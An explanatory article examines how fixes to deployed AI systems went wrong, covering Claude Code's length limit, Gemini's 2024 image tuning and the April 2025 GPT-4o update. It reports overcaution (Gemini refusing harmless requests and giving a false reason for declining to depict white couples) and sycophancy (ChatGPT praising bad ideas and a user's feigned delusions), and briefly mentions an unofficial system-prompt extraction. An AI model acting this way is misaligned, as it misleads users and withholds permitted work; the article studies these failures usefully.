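# When a fix to a deployed AI system's behavior causes a new public failure

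## How companies change a released AI system, and what counts as a failed fix

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tried to make its programming assistant, Claude Code, less wordy by instructing it to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later after finding that it had hurt the quality of the coding. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes this and two other mistakes from the same weeks.

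Companies routinely change their chatbots and image generators after release because users complain or staff notice unwanted behavior. A behavior fix corrects or improves how a released system responds, rather than adding an ability. Some behavior fixes have gone wrong in public, and several of the companies involved have since explained, in varying detail, what they had changed.

### Where a company can change behavior

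A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns from enormous collections of text. Post-training then shapes how it answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after a ChatGPT update went badly, describes two stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them with many reward signals, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. These signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. Each signal is weighted relative to the others, so adding one can weaken the influence of the existing ones.

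Post-training is slow. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in roughly its first year. If staff understand a flaw too late, the fix has to wait for the next round. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company traced its models' habit of using goblin metaphors to a reward signal only after GPT-5.5 had started training. Retraining also affects every conversation with the new version, and sometimes changes behavior outside the setting the company had in mind. The reward behind the goblin metaphors applied only to answers in a "Nerdy" personality, yet during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality.

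The system prompt is far quicker to edit. It is a set of standing instructions that the company places before every conversation and the user normally does not see. When the GPT-4o update went wrong in April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night. Restoring the previous model began on Monday and took about 24 hours. An edit applies to every conversation in the product, but not necessarily elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the prompt in the Claude apps do not affect the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software.

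That speed makes the system prompt well suited to temporary fixes. Drew Breunig (2025), in *Claude's System Prompt Changes Reveal Anthropic's Priorities*, compared the prompts for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and found that Anthropic had removed a set of short corrective instructions, including one about counting the letters in a word. The new model counted letters correctly without it. Breunig inferred that Anthropic had moved these corrections into post-training, which seems likely, since the company has described the same sequence elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm, that updates to the app's system prompt largely dealt with this, and that the company was working on a training fix for future releases.

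The drawback of a system prompt is that the same text has to work for every user. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) gives the example of a rule against bullet points. Breunig thinks the rule helped produce the previous version's cramped writing, which packed curt points into dense paragraphs. Anthropic later relaxed the rule and added an exception for friendly or emotional chats.

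Image generators often have another layer, prompt rewriting, in which a language model alters or expands the user's request before the image model receives it. In an example from Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, a one-line request for a raccoon in a top hat, in the style of Van Gogh, becomes a full paragraph with a bow tie, swirling brushstrokes and dramatic shadows. Google turns the feature on by default, but developers can turn it off. Microsoft's customers could not turn it off for DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image model that Microsoft retired in March 2026. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* says that rewriting applied to every request and was meant to make images more diverse as well as better. OpenAI's current guide for developers describes the same step. Microsoft's rewriter followed a written instruction, so changing that instruction was presumably about as quick as editing a system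 prompt. The new wording then affects every rewritten request, including those where the added detail makes no sense.

Reminders and filters act on a smaller share of conversations. A reminder is text that the company inserts partway through a chat. Anthropic's *System Prompts* entry for Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, lists six kinds, which the company may send when an automated classifier flags a message or some other condition is met. The reminder for long conversations is added to the end of the user's message. A filter uses a classifier to block or divert a request. In Claude Fable 5, for instance, requests that trigger the cybersecurity filter go to an older model. Reminders should be easy to edit because they are text. Filters can also change quickly, and Anthropic altered how one of Fable 5's filters behaved within two days of launch. The trigger for a reminder or filter determines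 how many conversations it affects. A trigger that is too broad leads to over-refusal, where the system declines a harmless request, or hedges its answer, because the request resembles a harmful one.

### The usual checks

According to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, the company starts vetting a new version with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of tests on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality that staff run before any user receives the model. These tests are good at revealing a drop in whatever staff thought to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, and its offline results generally looked fine. Evaluations can also miss a regression if they are too narrow. Anthropic tested its length limit for several weeks without seeing a regression, and found a 3%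 drop only when it later ran a wider set of evaluations.

Experts also spend time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". An experienced tester can notice an odd tone that no test measures, but this impression is hard to defend against good test scores. Some testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. The newsletter Interconnects estimated that such a review includes hundreds of signals, and said the hands-on testers were the ones who sensed trouble. It also noted that it is hard to pin down what is wrong with a strange model, which may partly explain why the testers' warning carried so little weight.

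In 2025, OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they focused on harm by malicious users, with further checks on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The company also tested for deception and hallucination (confidently invented facts), but mostly to track long-term progress. Neither set of tests covered a model's flattery of ordinary, well-meaning users.

An A/B test gives two versions of a system to different groups of users and compares their reactions. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These are decent evidence of what people like in the short run, but they are close to useless for detecting sycophancy, and may even mislead, because people often like agreeable answers.

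Some problems appear only in ordinary use. Gradual release extends a change to users in steps, so that a fault can surface while few people have the change. Someone still has to recognize the fault. Anthropic at first found it hard to tell early complaints about Claude Code from normal variation in feedback. OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update over two days and took two more to conclude that the model was misbehaving. Once a company recognizes a fault, its remaining tool is rollback, which limits the damage by returning users to an earlier version, provided an acceptable one exists.

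### Three conditions for a failed fix

A failed fix involves a known defect or complaint, a change meant to address it, and a new public failure that somebody can trace to that change. Tracing the failure is usually the hard part, because companies change these systems so often that almost any failure comes soon after an update, whatever its cause.

Google's Gemini image generator is an example of a failed fix. Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems in image generation and to show a range of people. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, and Google paused images of people after inaccurate and offensive pictures appeared. But the tuning was part of the feature from its launch, so it addressed defects in earlier image generators, not in a previous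 release of this one.

Claude Code's length limit also counts as a failed fix, and more clearly, because Anthropic knew its new model was verbose, wrote an instruction to curb this, and later measured the harm. The public complaints are harder to attribute to the limit. Users had been complaining about Claude Code since March, and Anthropic also traced their reports to two earlier changes, both of which it had fixed before it shipped the length limit.

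The GPT-4o update of April 2025 only loosely counts as a failed fix, because OpenAI was not repairing one particular defect. The update combined several intended improvements, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and memory, and OpenAI attributed the new failure to the combination. The goblin case fits even more loosely, because the goblins came from training for an optional personality. Both cases help show how a well-meant change can spread, but neither is good evidence about repairs.

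In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa after somebody edited its prompt. According to IT-Online, xAI said the edit was unauthorized and violated its internal policies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the edit had bypassed the company's review process. On that account, the edit was not an attempt to correct a defect. The incident shows how much one unreviewed prompt edit can change a chatbot's behavior, but it does not explain why reviewed changes fail.

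A second Grok failure, in July 2025, is harder to classify. xAI blamed a software update that unexpectedly brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). That account links the failure to a change, but whether it was a failed fix depends on what the update and the old instructions were for.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

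Only the company has the training records, internal test results and usage data, so its post-mortem, the published account of what went wrong and why, is often the only source for what it changed and when. The best post-mortems are informative, and Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, likened OpenAI's to the reports that engineers write after a service outage. But the company decides what to include. Raghavan wrote of "tuning" and did not mention prompt rewriting, so his account leaves unclear which layer Google had adjusted. OpenAI's post-mortem mentions the system prompt only as part of the remedy, but Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models there, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects (quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*). The two accounts are compatible, but a reader could not infer McLaughlin's from the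 official one.

When a company publishes its system prompts, anyone can compare the exact wording of different versions, which are often dated. As of July 2025, Anthropic and xAI published theirs and OpenAI and Google did not, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Readers still have to guess why the wording changed. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, sensibly guessed that a new ban on quoting lyrics was connected to a lawsuit by music publishers that had made the news days earlier. The published text is also incomplete. Anthropic publishes one version of its core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off, and keeps other versions private. The gap at xAI was more serious. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that a line the company had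 blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025 was missing from its published prompt history, which staff updated by hand.

Comparing scores across successive versions of a model can show that a behavior got worse, and by how much. The scores are weak evidence of the cause, because the versions may differ in data, rewards and instructions at once. OpenAI measured a 175% rise in ChatGPT's use of "goblin" after the launch of GPT-5.1, but did not find the first link to the cause until after GPT-5.4, months later.

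Experiments isolate the effect of a change by varying one thing and holding the rest fixed. Anthropic found the harm from its length limit through ablation, removing lines from the system prompt and measuring the effect of each. The 3% drop appeared in both of the models it tested. Outside researchers can seldom do the same with a commercial product because they lack the training data, the older versions and often the full prompt. They can train or alter their own models to test whether a narrow change can cause wide effects, but they still need the company's records of what it changed to connect such a result with a particular public failure.

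## Gemini's image generator in 2024: a correction for bias that falsified history

Google tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people because earlier generators had a real defect: they fell back on stereotypes whenever a request left race and gender open. People noticed this soon after OpenAI released its image model DALL-E 2 in April 2022. A request for a CEO usually produced a white man, and "angry man" produced Black men, according to Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024). The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) describes how the newspaper found the same problem in a later, open-source model, Stable Diffusion XL. When reporters asked for a person receiving social services, they got only non-white people, mostly with darker skin, although 63% of food stamp recipients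 in the United States were white. An article from The Verge, reproduced on downes.ca, adds that "a productive person" produced only white figures, nearly all of them men.

The models could usually draw other people if the user asked, but the defaults were a problem. They came largely from training images scraped from the web, where American and European associations dominate. OpenAI had also made the problem worse by accident when it filtered the training data. Its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that the filtering created or amplified biases toward certain demographics, which the company then had to correct. For the next model, OpenAI loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent images, and its *DALL·E 3 System Card* says that this reduced a bias against generating women.

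### What OpenAI did in 2022

Retraining a model on better data is slow and expensive, and in July 2022 OpenAI chose a cheaper fix. Its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique applied "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds when the technique was used. But a test of that kind cannot identify requests where diversity is a mistake.

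OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how the technique worked, but users found out almost at once. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes an experiment that Andy Baio posted on Twitter the same day. Baio gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got images of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa" and "Asian". The obvious explanation was that OpenAI had been adding such words to the end of some prompts, so the model received something like "a sign that spells woman" and drew the word on the sign.

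New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried variations on this. "A person holding a sign that says" produced a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK", and a request for a stick figure in front of a sign produced a man above the caption "BLACK MALE". Jamie Simon, a researcher at Berkeley, told the magazine that generated images rarely contain coherent text unless it is in the prompt. An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed the guess, saying that if a prompt described a generic person, the system added a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population".

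Offert and Phan objected that OpenAI had changed users' prompts instead of fixing the model, whose associations were as narrow as before. They were making a moral complaint about adding words that users did not write, but the method also has a practical weakness. An image model cannot distinguish the user's words from the company's, so it tries to draw both. The results therefore depend on when the system adds words. OpenAI said it did so when a prompt did not specify race or gender, a condition that works for prompts about firefighters. Ars Technica reports that the technique produced some awkward images at first, but that few people paid attention because OpenAI was still a small company. It also reports that OpenAI refined its instructions over time.

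### How Gemini handled a request

Google added image generation to its Bard chatbot on February 1, 2024, and renamed the chatbot Gemini later that month. Android Authority's *Google Bard's latest update turns your words into AI images* (2024) reported that the feature was free in most countries and ran on Imagen 2, Google's image model. Google's launch post, *Bard’s latest updates*, listed guardrails against violent, offensive and sexually explicit content, along with filters to keep the system from depicting named people.

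The Gemini chatbot interpreted each request and passed its version to Imagen 2, which drew the image. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* compared this to a manager relaying work to a subordinate. The article placed the fault in the chatbot's step, and noted that Google had not confirmed the instructions involved.

Google confirmed that it had used Imagen 2 and that its tuning to show a range of people was at fault. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, said that Google designed its image generation to reflect a global user base. Neither Krawczyk nor Raghavan said what the tuning consisted of. An Associated Press report, which WSVN ran as *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, fairly called Google's account a "partial explanation".

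Reporters and users proposed prompt rewriting as the missing explanation. Ars Technica thought that Gemini was inserting terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" before passing requests to Imagen 2. It cited Gemini's resemblance to DALL-E 2 and a user who claimed to have persuaded Gemini to describe its instructions. The user's claim is weak evidence because chatbots often invent such descriptions, though Ars Technica found this one consistent with how system prompts work. Some users also said that the old trick with the sign worked on Gemini.

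Margaret Mitchell, who formerly co-led Google's Ethical AI team, suggested two possible mechanisms to The Washington Post. Google might be adding ethnic terms to prompts without showing the user, perhaps at random, so that "portrait of a chef" became a portrait of an Indigenous chef. Or it might generate ten images, rank them by the people's skin tone, and show the user the top four. The pictures fit the first explanation better. One widely shared request for a Founding Father produced a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, another darker-skinned man and an Asian man. Ranking can only choose among images the model has already generated, and it seems unlikely that Imagen 2 would have generated four such Founding Fathers out of ten unless ethnic terms had been added to the prompt.

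Solana gives the most detailed account of the rewriting in *Google's Culture of Fear*, published by the news site Pirate Wires in March 2024. According to people close to the project, when Gemini recognized a request for a picture, it sent the request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite prompts. Google had trained this model using LoRA, a method that adapts a model with little compute by training a small set of added weights. Another language model generated the training examples from a diversity "preamble" several pages long. "Show me an auto mechanic" might become a request for an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, an African American woman holding a wrench and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat. The image model then checked the rewritten prompts against Google's safety policy, drew the pictures, and checked the pictures too.

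Solana's sources are anonymous and the article is openly hostile to Google's diversity work, so its claims about motives deserve caution. The technical passage is easier to believe because it is specific and fits the images that users received. It is also compatible with Raghavan's word "tuned", which engineers normally use for training. If the passage is right, the rule was partly in the weights of the rewriting model, which would have made it harder to remove than a line in a system prompt.

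### Three kinds of request

Raghavan's example of a request that should produce a range of people was someone walking a dog. People of every ethnicity walk dogs, the user hasn't expressed a preference, and the generator returns only a handful of pictures. If all of them showed the same sort of person, they would misrepresent dog walkers. Adding varied descriptions here has very little downside for the user and corrects the defect Google was worried about.

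The prompt "a white veterinarian with a dog" is different because the user has already said what the person should look like. A fairly crude rule can handle this by checking for words about race or gender and leaving the prompt unchanged if it finds any. OpenAI described this condition in 2022.

A request for a German soldier in 1943 gets past such a check because no word in it refers to race. Like a request for an auto mechanic, it names a kind of person without specifying ethnicity, so a rule that adds diversity whenever ethnicity is unspecified will add it here too. But the nationality and date nearly determine what the soldier looked like, and the system can recognize this only if it uses some knowledge of history when deciding whether to add anything. A human artist would presumably know that some of these pictures could offend, as GZERO Media's *AI doesn't understand race or history*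 observed. The language model that rewrote the requests probably had the relevant historical knowledge too, since chatbots answer such questions easily, but it needed training or instructions to apply that knowledge before rewriting.

The New York Times' *Google stops AI from creating human images after inaccuracies* describes a user who asked Gemini for an image of a German soldier in 1943. Gemini refused at first. When the user tried again with a misspelling, "a 1943 German Solidier", it produced several images of people of color in German uniforms.

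Asking for accuracy did not help much either. Ars Technica shows the results of a request for a "historically accurate" medieval British king, which were no more plausible than the soldiers. In *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*, Morris (2024) quotes a user who found that asking for more accurate Founding Fathers made the pictures worse. Hidden rewriting would explain this, because Imagen 2 would have received a vague request for accuracy along with a concrete description of somebody's ethnicity, which is much easier to draw.

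An instruction to leave historical subjects alone would have fixed the image of the soldier, but some of the other viral examples are less clear. Ars Technica suggested roughly that one such line was all Google needed, and Krawczyk promised to keep showing a range of people for open-ended prompts while tuning further for historical ones. The Washington Post pointed out that Viking trade routes reached Turkey and North Africa and that archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. The Catholic Church bars women from the papacy, but several of the cardinals then considered contenders to be the next pope were Black men from African countries. The prompt "an image of a pope" does not specify which pope, or whether a real one is meant. Context can therefore narrow the plausible range without reducing it to one kind of person, and a rule that can only switch the added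 diversity on or off will get some of these requests wrong either way.

The diversity correction in OpenAI's later product also depended on surface wording. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* examined DALL-E's expanded prompts and found that the phrase "a group of" seemed to trigger wording about diversity. A request for "rich people", without that phrase, produced a paragraph about ballrooms, chandeliers and champagne that did not mention diversity. This is an odd trigger, because the stereotype has more to do with whether people are rich than with whether the user calls them a group.

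### The refusals

Raghavan also said that over time the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. This over-refusal is a separate problem from the unwanted range of people. He did not explain what had made the model more cautious, even though the feature had been public for only three weeks.

The New York Times reported that Gemini generated images of Chinese and Black couples on request but refused requests for white couples, with a message that it could not generate people "based on specific ethnicities and skin tones". The message was false, since Gemini had just done so for other groups. *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024), an opinion essay in the same newspaper, gives more examples. Gemini responded with a lecture about harmful stereotypes when users asked for a picture in the style of Norman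 Rockwell, and told users that they could see Lenin but not Hitler.

Either fault alone would have looked like an ordinary malfunction, but together they could block both ways of getting a picture of a white person. If the user didn't mention race, the system might depict someone of another race, even when the request was for a medieval king. If the user explicitly asked for a white person, the system might refuse with a message describing the request as harmful. A former Google engineer wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. Users who ran into both faults understandably concluded that somebody had designed the system this way.

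Before Google turned the feature off, however, a Washington Post reporter tried half a dozen everyday requests, including a teacher, an engineer and a good-looking man, and Gemini produced white people for these. The Post concluded that it was unclear how widespread the problem had been. Viral posts don't reliably show how common it was, because people share the most absurd results they can get. The Post's results are evidence that Google had not simply removed white people from the generator. They don't contradict the reports about soldiers and white couples, because the Post's requests were all open ones, for which the tuning was supposed to produce a mixture.

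A general increase in caution still does not explain why the system treated "white" as more sensitive than "Black" or "Chinese". Something in the training or the filters must have distinguished between these terms. Google said it had not intended Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group, but it did not explain the difference.

### The pause and the slow return

Complaints spread on Wednesday, February 21, 2024, three weeks after the launch, and Elon Musk was among those who amplified them. Google replied that generating a wide range of people was generally good but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". The next morning it stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Raghavan's explanation followed on Friday. The next Tuesday, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses had been "completely unacceptable" and promised changes to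 how the company launches products. NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* reported that Pichai expected to relaunch the service within weeks. By early March, Fortune (2024) had attributed a $90 billion selloff in shares of Google's parent company to the controversy.

In August 2024, six months after the pause, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that Gemini would begin generating images of people again with a new model, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers in English. Google said it had made technical improvements, built better evaluations and carried out red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It still did not allow photorealistic images of identifiable people or any depictions of minors. Free users received Imagen 3 that October but could not use it to generate people, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful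 AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024). Li's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reported the first signs of the feature on free accounts in early 2025, about a year after the pause.

The gap may have been long partly because Google had no earlier version without the tuning to restore, since every release of the feature had included it. Removing the tuning would presumably have brought back the old stereotypes and caused a separate scandal. Google's remaining option was to switch off images of people until it had something better.

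### Competing explanations

Many critics saw the episode as a product of ideology. The essay in The New York Times argued that "woke A.I." was a technical description of the results and not an insult, and cited Gemini's written answers as well as its pictures. For example, Gemini would argue for being child-free but not for having a large family. Former employees blamed the company's culture. One former AI researcher at Google Brain told The Free Press that the model was "just a reflection of the people who trained it" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2024).

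The ideological explanation has some merit, but it doesn't account well for the images that caused the most embarrassment. A company's values influence which defects it thinks worth correcting, and one of Solana's sources said that the team spent perhaps half its engineering hours on diversity. The uneven refusals also suggest that Google worried more about one kind of offense than another. But nobody at Google had an obvious political reason to want Black and Asian Nazis, and The Verge noted that some of the pictures in effect erased the history of discrimination. Meta's image generator also produced Black Founding Fathers, and Ars Technica had noticed a similar hidden diversity rule in it two months before the Gemini affair. The two companies may have shared a culture, but they had certainly made a similar technical choice, and that choice is enough to produce the error.

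Sergey Brin, Google's cofounder, said the failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing". A few historical prompts would certainly have exposed it. But people close to the project told Solana that the team had been warned about "overdiversification" before launch. If that is true, releasing the feature despite the warning was a bigger problem than failing to find the fault. Solana scorns diversity programs but ends up describing them as a symptom of an organization in which teams rarely talked to each other and nobody was in charge.

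Mitchell's explanation lies between these two. In an essay for Time, she argued that Google had skipped a basic step of AI ethics, which is to list a system's foreseeable uses and misuses and design for each. The next step is to work through the likely errors in each context, especially those that most harm groups who already face discrimination. Mitchell thought Google had done this largely right. Its staff had foreseen that the generator would overrepresent white people in neutral or flattering scenes, but they had either not foreseen that people would ask for historical pictures or not acted on it, so they treated all uses the same way.

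Mitchell also suggested why Google saw one risk and missed the other. Google could easily foresee that a generator biased toward white people would be a public relations disaster, particularly after its photo app labeled two Black people as gorillas in 2015. Google had responded to that error by stopping the app from labeling anything as a gorilla, monkey or ape, and the New York Times reported that the block was still in place in 2024. Mitchell's explanation, which she acknowledged was a guess, was that the staff best at anticipating uses had less power than the engineers. She is not a neutral observer, since Google fired her after she and her co-lead warned about the risks of language models.

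Her main argument still fits the evidence on the unwanted range of people better than the alternatives. It explains why the tuning worked tolerably for images of engineers and teachers but went wrong for soldiers and popes, without assuming that anyone at Google wanted the result. It also relies less on hindsight than such arguments usually do, because historical scenes are an obvious thing to ask an image generator for. The argument explains the refusals less well, because someone could have listed "a white couple" as a foreseeable request and still not known that the model would become more cautious over time.

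Mitchell also told The Washington Post that companies should focus on curating their training data instead of correcting the output afterward. This would suit the three kinds of request fairly well. A model that learns from more varied pictures of dog walkers can still learn that German soldiers in 1943 were overwhelmingly white, whereas hidden words apply to every subject that triggers them. But the Post observed that companies usually respond to bad press with system-level rules because these are cheaper than filtering billions of images or fine-tuning the model.

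### The political aftermath

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order on the AI models that US federal agencies may buy. Its first example is "one major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order does not name the model, but it probably drew on the Gemini episode. The viral posts about Gemini had the same three subjects, and TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* linked the passage to the Gemini and Meta cases of 2024.

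The order says that the model had been trained to put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy, which is more than the evidence supports. Google said only that its tuning had failed to account for some cases. The order directs agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and politically neutral, and lets vendors meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. Agency heads decide whether the principles apply to other kinds of AI model, which would include image models such as Imagen 2.

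## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: separate improvements that together produced flattery

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made the chatbot flatter its users. OpenAI restored the previous version within days, which Google could not do with its Gemini image generator fourteen months earlier because every version had included the tuning at fault. But later reporting suggests that the previous version of GPT-4o was also too flattering.

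### The rollout and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. Chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI later admitted that it had expected a fairly subtle change and had said too little about it in the release notes. Users complained right away. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, edited the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began the rollback on Monday. They spread the rollback over about 24 hours to avoid causing new faults. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* reports that free users had the old model back by Tuesday, April 29, when OpenAI was still restoring it for paying subscribers.

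The system prompt may have been part of the problem. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt from before and after OpenAI's correction. The first version instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". The second instructed it to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The extraction is unofficial, but it fits Aidan McLaughlin's remark about the update's system message. An instruction to match the user's mood would plausibly make a flattering model worse, since it would respond to excitement with more excitement. The prompt is probably not the whole explanation, because OpenAI still fully rolled back the update after changing it. Joanne Jang, then head of model behavior at OpenAI, said in a Reddit Q&A that system prompts were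 too blunt a tool for something as nuanced as disagreeing gracefully.

For many people the update was merely irritating. When Goldman asked ChatGPT for feedback on an outline, it called the material "absolutely pivotal". Some of the replies VentureBeat (2025) collected were worse. One Reddit user proposed selling "shit on a stick" as a gag gift, and ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and the model praised the user's clarity and self-trust. Someone with real delusions might well have received the same praise, since the model could not detect the pretense.

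As with Gemini, the viral examples do not show how common such replies were. But OpenAI, which had its own usage data, described the problem in similar terms, saying the model had validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on the night of April 29. OpenAI had intended the update to make ChatGPT's default personality more intuitive and effective. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which had produced responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In the post, OpenAI did not say what had changed in training, what its tests had found, or that some of its staff had been uneasy. Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin".

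OpenAI published a second, much more useful explanation on May 2. The company said that staff often test many small training changes independently and then combine them into one model. The fresher data and the better use of user feedback and memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations) had each looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each might have contributed to sycophancy once combined.

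OpenAI was most specific about user feedback. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often helpful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it can favor responses that agree with the user. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It was less sure about memory, which sometimes made sycophancy worse but did not seem to increase it broadly. It did not explain how fresher data could have made the model more flattering.

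The two explanations are not fully consistent. In the first, OpenAI said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models. In the second, it said the update had introduced an additional reward based on them. Willison took this to mean that OpenAI had never used the ratings this way before, which surprised him because the company had been collecting them for a couple of years. Perhaps OpenAI had previously used them in another part of training, or added a new signal to an existing one. If the signal was new, staff had little experience weighting it.

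### How two acceptable changes can add up to a bad one

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are not OpenAI's. Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. Training scores each possible reply on a main reward, for being accurate and useful, and on approval, for how likely the user is to give it a thumbs-up. A candid reply scores 0.9 on the main reward and 0.5 on approval. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The two weights sum to one, so if approval has weight *w*, the main reward has weight 1 − *w*. The total scores are:

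- Candid reply: 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.9 − 0.4*w*
- Flattering reply: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The totals are equal when 0.7*w* = 0.3, so *w* is 3/7, or about 0.43. The flattering reply has a higher total than the candid one only when *w* is above that value.

Now suppose that approval starts with no weight, and two teams each propose a change that adds 0.25.

| Changes in the model | Weight on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
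|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.900 | 0.600 |
| Either one alone | 0.25 | 0.800 | 0.675 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.700 | 0.750 |

Each team tests its own change, finds that the candid reply still wins, and correctly reports that the change is acceptable. With both changes, the flattering reply wins by 0.05. The lead is narrow, but training repeats the comparison many times, so the model's habits can shift a lot.

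Each change reduces the candid reply's initial lead of 0.3 by 0.175, so two changes are enough to make the flattering reply win, even if they don't interact in any complicated way. A team that measured the size of the lead, and not just which reply won, could have seen that a second change of the same size would reverse it. But it would first have needed a test that compared candid and flattering replies.

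The real update was messier, because fresher data and better memory are not obviously changes to reward weights. A single change that added 0.5 to the weight on approval would also have done the same damage as the two smaller ones, and something close to that may have happened. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that teams examined the update's ingredients after the rollback and found that "the culprit" was the excessive weight OpenAI had given in training to the exchanges that users liked.

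OpenAI and the Times both attribute the flattery to user feedback, but they differ on whether the other changes mattered. OpenAI wrote its account within days of the rollback and called it an early account, while the Times wrote seven months later but covered the cause in a couple of sentences. OpenAI could test this with an ablation, retraining the model without each change in turn and measuring sycophancy each time, but neither account describes such a test. The update may be a case of individually safe changes that became harmful in combination, as people often say, but the evidence for this is one tentative paragraph from OpenAI.

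### What the checks reported

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on offline evaluations of intelligence and safety. The offline evaluations of behavior also generally looked good, but none tested for sycophancy.

Four employees told the Times that users in the A/B tests preferred the answers of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. This result was probably accurate too. Jang said after the rollback that some people had liked the outgoing personality, particularly for brainstorming and design.

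OpenAI was partly testing the model on the same signal it had used for training, because A/B tests also count thumbs-up ratings. A model trained on those ratings should do well on such a test whether it earned them through better answers or through flattery. The daily return rate does not separate the two either, because people may also come back more often to a chatbot that flatters them.

Only the expert testers raised a concern. According to OpenAI, some felt the model was "slightly off" or worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The Times describes a clearer warning. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

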